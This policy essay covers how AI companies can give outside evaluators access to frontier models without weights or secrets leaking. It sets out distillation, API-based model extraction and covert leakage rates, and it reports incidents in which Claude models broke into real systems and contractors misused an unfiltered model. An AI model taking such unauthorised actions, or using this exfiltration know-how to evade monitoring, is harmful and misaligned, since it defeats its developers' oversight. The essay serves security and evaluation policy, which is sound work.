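Distillation, or training another model on a model's answers, requires far less data than stealing the weights. According to rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if someone collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and training on them produces a real improvement in a high-risk area, such as coding, hacking or biology. If each transcript is 20 kilobytes, 10,000 of them take up 200 megabytes, which would take less than six hours to send at the limit of 10 kilobytes a second.

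Brown and colleagues note that models trained this way typically perform significantly worse than the model they imitate. But a competitor who is a year behind may be happy with a partial improvement that costs almost nothing.

Anthropic's main defence is to make the transcripts less useful for training. It summarises the model's reasoning before users see it, and a smaller model paraphrases much of the text that the main model writes between steps of a long task. To test these defences, Anthropic trained other models on transcripts. The defences clearly reduced how much those models improved at coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get around them, and in August they covered only Claude Fable 5.

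These defences don't suit outside evaluators, who often need to read a model's original reasoning because a paraphrase might leave out the sentence in which the model plans to cheat. METR, for example, read the raw reasoning of four companies' models in early 2026.

An output check would fit better. Evaluators could read all the transcripts inside the company's system and take out only their findings and a few quotations. Someone would notice a request to export 10,000 transcripts, and evaluators rarely need to publish that many. SecureLab's researchers already work this way, both at home and in a secure room.

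According to rud.is, Anthropic expects stealing its models' weights to become more attractive as it makes it harder to copy the models through their answers (distillation).

### Inferring parts of a model

Detailed outputs can reveal information about the model that produced them. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues worked out the exact final layer of a commercial language model using only its public API. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers warned them, which made this particular attack harder. Charnock and colleagues cite the work as evidence that a grey-box evaluator could infer a model's size and design from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.

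The final layer is a small part of a large model. In a trillion-weight model with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments, each represented by 16,000 numbers, the final layer would have 1.6 billion weights, or 0.16% of the total. Nobody could run the model with that layer alone. No public work appears to have recovered a whole frontier model this way. An attacker would mainly learn about the model's design, which a competitor might value.

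Companies can reduce the risk by rounding the probabilities or returning only the highest few. Both measures make the probabilities less useful to evaluators, who may want to know how likely a very rare answer is. A company that trusts an evaluator enough to offer white-box access has less reason to worry about this risk, because the evaluator can already see much of the design.

### Small secrets

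Some of an AI company's most valuable secrets are small. A description of a new training method might fill ten pages, or about 30 kilobytes of text, which could be sent in three seconds without exceeding the limit. A researcher could also remember the main idea. A password or an encryption key is even smaller and might give access to something larger.

Better detection can slow the theft of weights, but it does not solve this problem. Rinberg and Karvonen's team tested a check that a server's answers are ones the model would really give, which leaves a thief little room to hide other data in them. For one 30-billion-weight model, the check cut the share of traffic that could carry stolen data to less than 0.5%. On a server that sends out a terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

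*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) improves on this with a check that can run after every answer without causing more and more false alarms. But the check did not always catch leaks of a few hundredths of a bit per token (a word or part of a word) within 250 answers. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a terabyte would take about 270 trillion tokens, which is impractical, but leaking a one-kilobyte secret would take only about 270,000, roughly the length of two novels.

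The best protection is to keep such secrets out of the session. An evaluator testing whether a model can design a virus doesn't need to see how the company trained the model. Data services follow the same principle when they give each project its own space. The principle is harder to apply to white-box research, because the code that runs a model shows how the company designed it. It also conflicts with the purpose of some evaluations. METR needed confidential evidence to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and no technical limit could have let its staff understand that evidence without learning it.

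### Harmful use during the session

An evaluator can do harm without taking any part of the model. Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator could use a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests to help with a cyberattack. The useful part of the model's answer might be a page of code.

It is hard to say how little data useful help requires. In compression experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, a small model, Claude Haiku, asked a stronger one, Claude Opus, ten yes-or-no questions about each problem that Haiku had got wrong and Opus could solve. With the ten answers, which carry ten bits in total, Haiku solved 23% to 72% of these problems on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones.

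Most of that improvement probably did not come from Opus. Haiku solved 19% of a set of school mathematics problems when it answered its own questions, and 23% with Opus's help. On a harder mathematics contest, it did slightly better alone. The clearest gain was in geometry, where Opus's answers raised the share of problems solved from 28% to 37%. Ten bits can therefore help somewhat, but much less than the headline figures suggest. Either way, a cap designed to protect a terabyte of weights would not restrict a conversation.

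In one case, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work, but nobody took any weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for about two weeks the contractors could reach Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip in April 2026, contained it within 90 minutes, and closed the route the same day.

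The model itself can also cause harm during a test. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards in an outside organisation's test environment, which had internet access by mistake. The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar problem that month in tests that deliberately allowed internet access. It ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs a model took unauthorised action against real targets, according to rud.is.

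Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules. By default, the test environment may connect only to the model's API, and evaluators must keep the API keys outside it. Before a test, they should have the model try to escape, under close supervision. During the test, software should continuously monitor the model's reasoning and actions and stop any run that goes beyond its permitted targets. These rules all concern the computers the model can reach, so they apply wherever the evaluator sits.

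The best control on human misuse is probably a record of every request, which the company can review during the session. A supervisor in the room would have to understand what the evaluator was typing, and would find misuse hard to recognize because legitimate tests of dangerous abilities also involve alarming requests. Software would have the same trouble telling them apart, but the company can at least compare each request with the agreed test plan.

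Review has to cover most of the traffic to work. rud.is reports that one of Anthropic's monitors examined only 0.2% of some internal API traffic. At that rate, if someone sent 100 harmful requests, there would be an 18% chance that the monitor examined at least one. A company could check every request from a few dozen evaluators, but not in a double-blind test. There, it has to rely on reviewing the test code beforehand and restricting who receives the answers.

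### How much data does each kind of research need?

The value of a speed limit depends on whether researchers can work within it. Suppose an evaluator asks the trillion-weight model 10,000 questions and gets a 500-token answer to each. The model has 100 layers, each of which produces 16,000 two-byte numbers per token. These are round figures for illustration, since companies rarely publish the real ones.

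| Type of access | What leaves the system | Size | Time at 10 kilobytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Text of the answers | 20 megabytes | 33 minutes |
| Grey-box | The 20 likeliest choices for each token, with their probabilities | 0.6 gigabytes | 17 hours |
| Grey-box | The probability of every possible token | 1 terabyte | 3.2 years |
| White-box | One layer's activations for the last token of each answer | 0.3 gigabytes | 9 hours |
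| White-box | All activations for the answers | 16 terabytes | 51 years |

Black-box work needs the least data, and most such work would fit under a tight limit. Grey-box work usually needs more, and white-box work can need more data than the model contains. One token produces 3.2 megabytes of activations (16,000 × 100 × 2 bytes), so a 500-token answer produces 1.6 gigabytes. A full set of gradients has one number for every weight. At two bytes per number, it would be twice the size of the model, which stores each weight in one byte.

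A limit loose enough to let all this data out would not protect the weights, but the evaluator rarely needs the data on her own machine. If she wants to find the pattern of activations that appears when the model suspects it is being tested, she can send in a program that compares activations across all 10,000 answers and returns the pattern. For one layer, the pattern is 16,000 numbers, or 32 kilobytes, which takes about three seconds to send out. Researchers who use the National Deep Inference Fabric already work this way.

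If the analysis stays inside, the company has to provide computing power and storage next to the weights. The evaluator has to run her software on the company's machines, where the company might be able to see what she is looking for, and she cannot browse freely through the raw activations at home. Working this way is easier than emailing jobs to the old ANDRE system, but exploratory work would still be slower than on a model she had downloaded.

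### Which risks depend on where the user sits?

A secure room adds little protection against theft of the complete weights over the network if the speed limit is between the weights and the researcher's desktop. A room in the same building as the servers could even add a risk, because a thief who can reach the machines can plug in a drive and avoid the slow connection. Brown and colleagues assume in their calculations that the thief has no such physical access, so a visitor's room should be well away from the hardware.

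A secure room gives some protection against distillation. An output check can stop a researcher from exporting 10,000 transcripts but not from photographing them. If the transcripts total 200 megabytes and a screen shows three kilobytes of text, photographing them all would take about 67,000 screens, or 93 hours at five seconds each. A supervisor in the room would probably notice someone doing this for more than two working weeks, but at home it might go unnoticed. The company could also detect it remotely, since few honest evaluators page through transcripts that fast for days.

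Secure rooms matter most for protecting small secrets. A single photograph could capture a patient's record or a page about a training method, and a room that keeps phones out would prevent that.

The room helps prevent harmful use of the model mainly because someone can check who is at the keyboard. The contractors who misused Mythos Preview needed only a key, and a key works from anywhere unless the company ties it to a place or device. A terminal that checks fingerprints, like CASD's, would provide much of the same protection in an evaluator's own office.

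## When does access to weights need a supervised facility?

A supervised facility is worth its cost mainly when researchers have to run unapproved software directly on the weight files, or when a company expects a foreign state to try hard to steal the model. For most other work, a bandwidth limit and a well-controlled terminal give similar protection.

### RAND's five security levels

AI companies and governments often describe the protection of weights using a scale from RAND (2024), an American research organisation. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and governments, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. They defined five security levels (SLs) by the attackers that each level could probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

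| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A second proof of identity at login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Guarded data centres; strict rules on remote work |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, corporate spies and disgruntled employees | Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services | Hardware limits on output; no personal devices near the machines |
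| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; "supervised access for everyone" |

Supervision of everyone with access appears only at the top level, which RAND judged nobody could yet reach in 2024.

The scale reflects expert judgement rather than measured rates of theft. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impractical. Some called limits on output extremely useful, and others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

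### A draft standard for the top level

In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with AI companies, data centre operators and government security specialists, published a non-binding first draft of a standard for the top level, SL5. The task force wants companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029.

Thiergart and colleagues, who wrote it, assume an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They have in mind a company that is close to automating its own AI research and uses its best models mainly for that rather than selling access to them.

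Such a company would work on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, "weight enclaves" would hold the weights and the programs that use them directly. A weight enclave is a group of isolated machines in one building, unlike a hardware enclave, which is part of a single processor. Hardware would limit how fast data could leave each weight enclave, but the draft lets companies set the rate.

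Every terminal with a network path to the weights would have to be in a "Red Zone". This is a shielded room built to a selection of the rules that American intelligence agencies use for their own secure rooms:

- The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken, soundproofed barrier, normally without windows.
- Shielding keeps in the faint radio signals that computers give off, which an eavesdropper could otherwise use to work out what they are processing.
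- People enter through two interlocking doors that admit only those who have proved their identity.
- Wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video-conferencing equipment are banned.
- Two authorised people must be present at all times.

Nobody could connect from home. Staff in a distant city had to work from another Red Zone, linked to the first by encrypted lines.

Anyone without the highest internal clearance would need a constant escort who has it. An outside evaluator working there for four 40-hour weeks would take up at least 160 hours of escort time, or 320 hours if the visitor did not count as one of the two authorised people. In the second case, if the company had cleared only 20 people, a tenth of them would be occupied with escorting the visitor.

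These rooms address risks that remain even though the bandwidth cap should already stop someone at a terminal from copying the whole model. The draft is also meant to protect research methods, software and the models' answers, which are small enough to leak despite the cap. Because the cap applies only to outgoing data, it also doesn't stop an intruder from sending in commands that sabotage a model. Thiergart and colleagues accept that a company concerned only about theft of weights and encryption keys could follow fewer of the building rules.

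### Research by trial and error

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, often by trial and error. Suppose one wants to know why a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. She changes some activations in one layer, checks the model's answer, tries the next layer, and then rewrites her program because the result surprised her. She might run 30 small experiments in a day.

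Under the draft, her experiments would have to run inside a weight enclave, which bans interactive coding. The company would have to test each program and sign it cryptographically before it could run. If this took one working day per program and each experiment depended on the one before, her day's work would take six weeks.

She could develop her method on a weaker model in the wider network, where the draft allows quick experiments. But a weaker model may not recognise tests at all, so a method that works on it might fail on the model she wants to study. If she wrote code elsewhere, the company would have to screen it for hidden attacks before bringing it in.

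A better solution would be for the company to approve one flexible program in advance. The researcher could then choose the layer, the words and the replacement values as settings, without submitting new code. The draft allows outside programs to send requests to the enclave, so it seems to permit this. If only three of her 30 experiments needed new code, she could finish in about four days.

A program with enough settings can do almost anything, which makes it hard to review. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could combine individually approved operations to smuggle out data, so reviewers would have to consider what the settings could do together. AI could speed up the review, but the draft also warns of inputs designed to fool AI code reviewers.

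### Why data services could move the terminal home

Data services and the SL5 Task Force started from a similar design, in which the files stay on a protected server and people work from terminals. The data services later let many researchers connect from home, while the task force wants the terminals in a shielded room.

The main reason for the difference is who the attacker is likely to be. A data service mostly worries about a researcher who publishes a careless table or looks up a neighbour, and a locked room adds little protection against either. A foreign intelligence service could in theory pick up signals from an economist's monitor, but it is unlikely to do so to obtain wage survey data.

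A state that wants a frontier model may also attack through an honest researcher. RAND points out that a $180 USB cable can give someone full remote control of a device. An agent posing as a plumber could replace the cable on the researcher's desk with one of these, then use her session without her knowledge. Accreditation, oaths and penalties would not prevent this, because she has not broken any rule.

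A supervised facility is also more practical when it has few users. Making all of ONS's roughly 1,500 active researchers travel to one would be a heavy burden. If a few dozen people need direct access to a model's weights, a company can more easily give each of them a seat in a guarded room.

Still, data services hold some records that states want, such as large collections of genomes, and many AI models are not worth a billion-dollar operation to steal. A company should therefore choose controls for each model based on who would want it, rather than treat all weights as more sensitive than all microdata.

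### What supervision adds

The best argument for a supervised room is that the company knows who is in it. Guards and a second person in the room make it much harder for someone to borrow a researcher's login or threaten her into using it. The company also has fewer places to protect. If 50 researchers work at home, it depends on the security of 50 homes and their networks, which it can rarely inspect.

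A room without phones or cameras also protects secrets short enough to read off a screen. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) apply RAND's approach to techniques for improving AI systems. They warn that some of these techniques could leak through "a brief conversation, or an observed screen", and expect that protecting them from the most capable states could require isolated facilities and restrictions on remote work and travel.

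But they emphasise compartmentalisation most, which means showing each person only what that person needs. Once a company has kept secrets the researcher doesn't need out of the session, it can decide whether what remains justifies using a secure room.

An escort may not recognise misuse of the model, so the company would still need to review the researcher's code and check her outputs.

### Who would be left out

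Supervised rooms would probably be scarce, because each needs special construction and cleared staff. An evaluator in London might have to fly to San Francisco to make a ten-minute correction. David Henderson had a much milder version of this problem when he travelled from the Highlands to Edinburgh once a fortnight.

Vetting also takes time, and evaluators sometimes get less than a week with a model, which is too short for a background investigation with interviews. A company would have to clear evaluators long before it needed them, and would probably favour a few established groups over newcomers.

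Foreign evaluators such as the UK's AI Security Institute, one of the most experienced testers of frontier models, might not get clearance at all. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how companies should screen people who are not US citizens. They are also unsure how far companies can monitor staff in California and Illinois, which have strict privacy laws.

A rule that requires travel could also disadvantage disabled researchers. Ritchie found that home access had helped them use confidential data. A ban on wireless devices would need exceptions for many modern hearing aids, insulin pumps and glucose monitors.

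The most serious objection is that evaluators would depend on the company they are assessing. The company would own the building, supply the escorts and approve the code. It could delay an awkward experiment by reviewing the code slowly, and evaluators could not easily prove that the delay was deliberate. Under the draft, the company's own security chief would certify the room. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of such self-certification as an open question.

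### How courts handle the same conflict

American courts have long had to let one side in a lawsuit inspect the other's secrets. In a patent case, for example, one company's experts may need to read the other's source code. The federal court for northern California, which covers Silicon Valley, has a model order for such cases. Under it, the owner puts the code on a computer without internet access in a secured room, usually at its lawyers' office. The visiting experts can search and read the code but not copy it, though they can ask for limited portions on paper.

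The order also restricts the code's owner, which may watch the visitors only to make sure they do not record, copy or transmit the code, and not to learn what they are looking for. If the two sides disagree, for instance about how many pages the visitors can print, a judge decides.

Courts have used similar arrangements for AI training data. In 2024, lawyers for authors suing OpenAI got permission to inspect its training data at its San Francisco office, on a computer without internet access and with no phones or cameras in the room. In a separate case brought by the *New York Times* and other newspapers, OpenAI provided virtual machines where their experts could search the data. That November, after the experts had searched for more than 150 hours, OpenAI's engineers erased the work saved on one machine. The newspapers' lawyers did not think this was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a settings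 change that the lawyers had requested.

The newspapers could complain to a judge, but an evaluator who is at the company by invitation has nobody similar to appeal to. A contract could partly solve this problem by naming an independent arbitrator and limiting what the company may watch. It should also let evaluators keep their notes and results on storage that an independent operator controls, so that the company can't read or erase them.

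The comparison is limited because experts in a patent case mostly read code, which a human can understand, and seldom need to run it on expensive computers. Evaluators have to run software on the weights, so their host must provide computing power as well as a desk and a screen.

### A framework without a room

RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, has proposed a framework that matches controls to the type of access instead of the attacker. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project. The framework is for outside companies and independent researchers, not government regulators.

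Hurel and colleagues rate each type of access as a low, medium or high risk for several kinds of harm, including theft of the model, tampering with it and getting around its safeguards. Permission to change a model's internals carries the most risk overall, because an attacker could insert a hidden instruction or remove safety features. Reading the internals carries a high risk of theft. Sending queries is among the least risky types of access, but it still carries a high risk that someone will get around the safeguards. The researchers call these ratings indicative and expect to revise them as evidence accumulates.

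The paper's recommended controls include hardware enclaves, systems that do not allow exports, session logs, personnel screening and logins that expire automatically. They do not include a supervised room, although the paper names state-sponsored groups among the likely attackers. This suggests that many kinds of access could be made safer without a room. It doesn't show that rooms are unnecessary, because the framework does not specify how strong an attack its controls could stop.

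RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, from an event in May 2026, describes current approaches to access as "fragmented and largely dependent on private companies". A shared framework would at least make it easier to tell when a company required a supervised room for work that other companies allow remotely.

### Where four projects could take place

To choose where researchers will work, a company needs to consider the type of access and the likely attacker. Suppose a company wants to stop criminals, corporate spies and dishonest insiders, as at RAND's third security level. Its model has a trillion weights, and the connection between them and researchers' desktops has limited bandwidth. An outside group proposes four projects.

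**Black-box testing can be done from home.** Suppose a researcher wants to send 10,000 questions to a model that is already on sale, to test whether it flatters users. Any customer could ask the same questions, so a supervised room would protect nothing. The company should tie her API key to her computer and make it expire when the project ends. If the company switches off the model's safety filters for her, she should work from her institution, and the company should review her requests during the session.

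Another researcher wants to find the pattern of activations that appears when the model recognises a test. He sends in programs, which run beside the weights and return only a summary. Because he never opens the weight file and his results are small, the bandwidth limit and an output check address most of the risk of theft. His session may still reveal something about the model's design, so he should work in a lockable office at his institution, on a terminal with a fingerprint reader like CASD's. If a photograph of the design could do the company serious harm, he should use a shared access point instead.

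**Fine-tuning at a shared access point.** A biologist wants to train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests so she can measure how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. RUSI's framework gives this kind of change its highest overall risk rating, but the company can avoid most of the risk of tampering by giving her a separate copy on its own servers and deleting it afterwards. The main danger is that a page of the model's answers could help a terrorist. She could work in a booth like a SafePod, where someone could check her identity and lock away her phone. The company would have to inspect the booth, install its own terminal and insist that the camera stays on. If early tests showed that the answers were useful enough to help cause mass deaths, she should move to a supervised facility. Fine-tuning the model to summarise contracts would carry much less risk, and a researcher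 could do that from their own institution.

**Direct inspection of the weight files needs a supervised facility.** For example, a computer scientist might suspect that someone has hidden a backdoor in the model, a secret trigger that changes its behaviour, and want to explore the raw files with software that he keeps rewriting. His software has to read every weight, so it could also copy them, and reviewing each version would make the search very slow. He should instead work under supervision on the company's machines, with no network connection and no drives of his own. The company should keep or wipe the machines when he leaves.

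Some requests to inspect the files do not need this much access. If he only wanted to confirm that two files were identical, an approved program could calculate a 32-byte digital fingerprint of each and send both to him at his institution.

The answers change if the company expects a top-priority attack by a state and adopts the SL5 draft:

| Project | Against criminals and insiders | Under the SL5 draft |
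|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model | Home | Home if the model is on public sale; a shielded room if it runs only on the isolated network |
| Activation analysis | Institution | Shielded room, with approved code |
| Fine-tuning to remove refusals | Shared access point | Shielded room, with approved code |
| Exploring the weight files | Supervised facility | Shielded room, but with no interactive coding |

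The computer scientist would lose the most. A supervised facility lets him experiment freely because someone is watching, but the draft requires both supervision and advance approval of his code. He could still look for a backdoor, but he would have to wait for the company to review each program before he ran it.

Shielded rooms take years to plan and build, so companies can't wait for evidence of a state attack before deciding whether to build them. If a company designs the rooms only for its own staff, they may have no space for outside evaluators when access rules become stricter.
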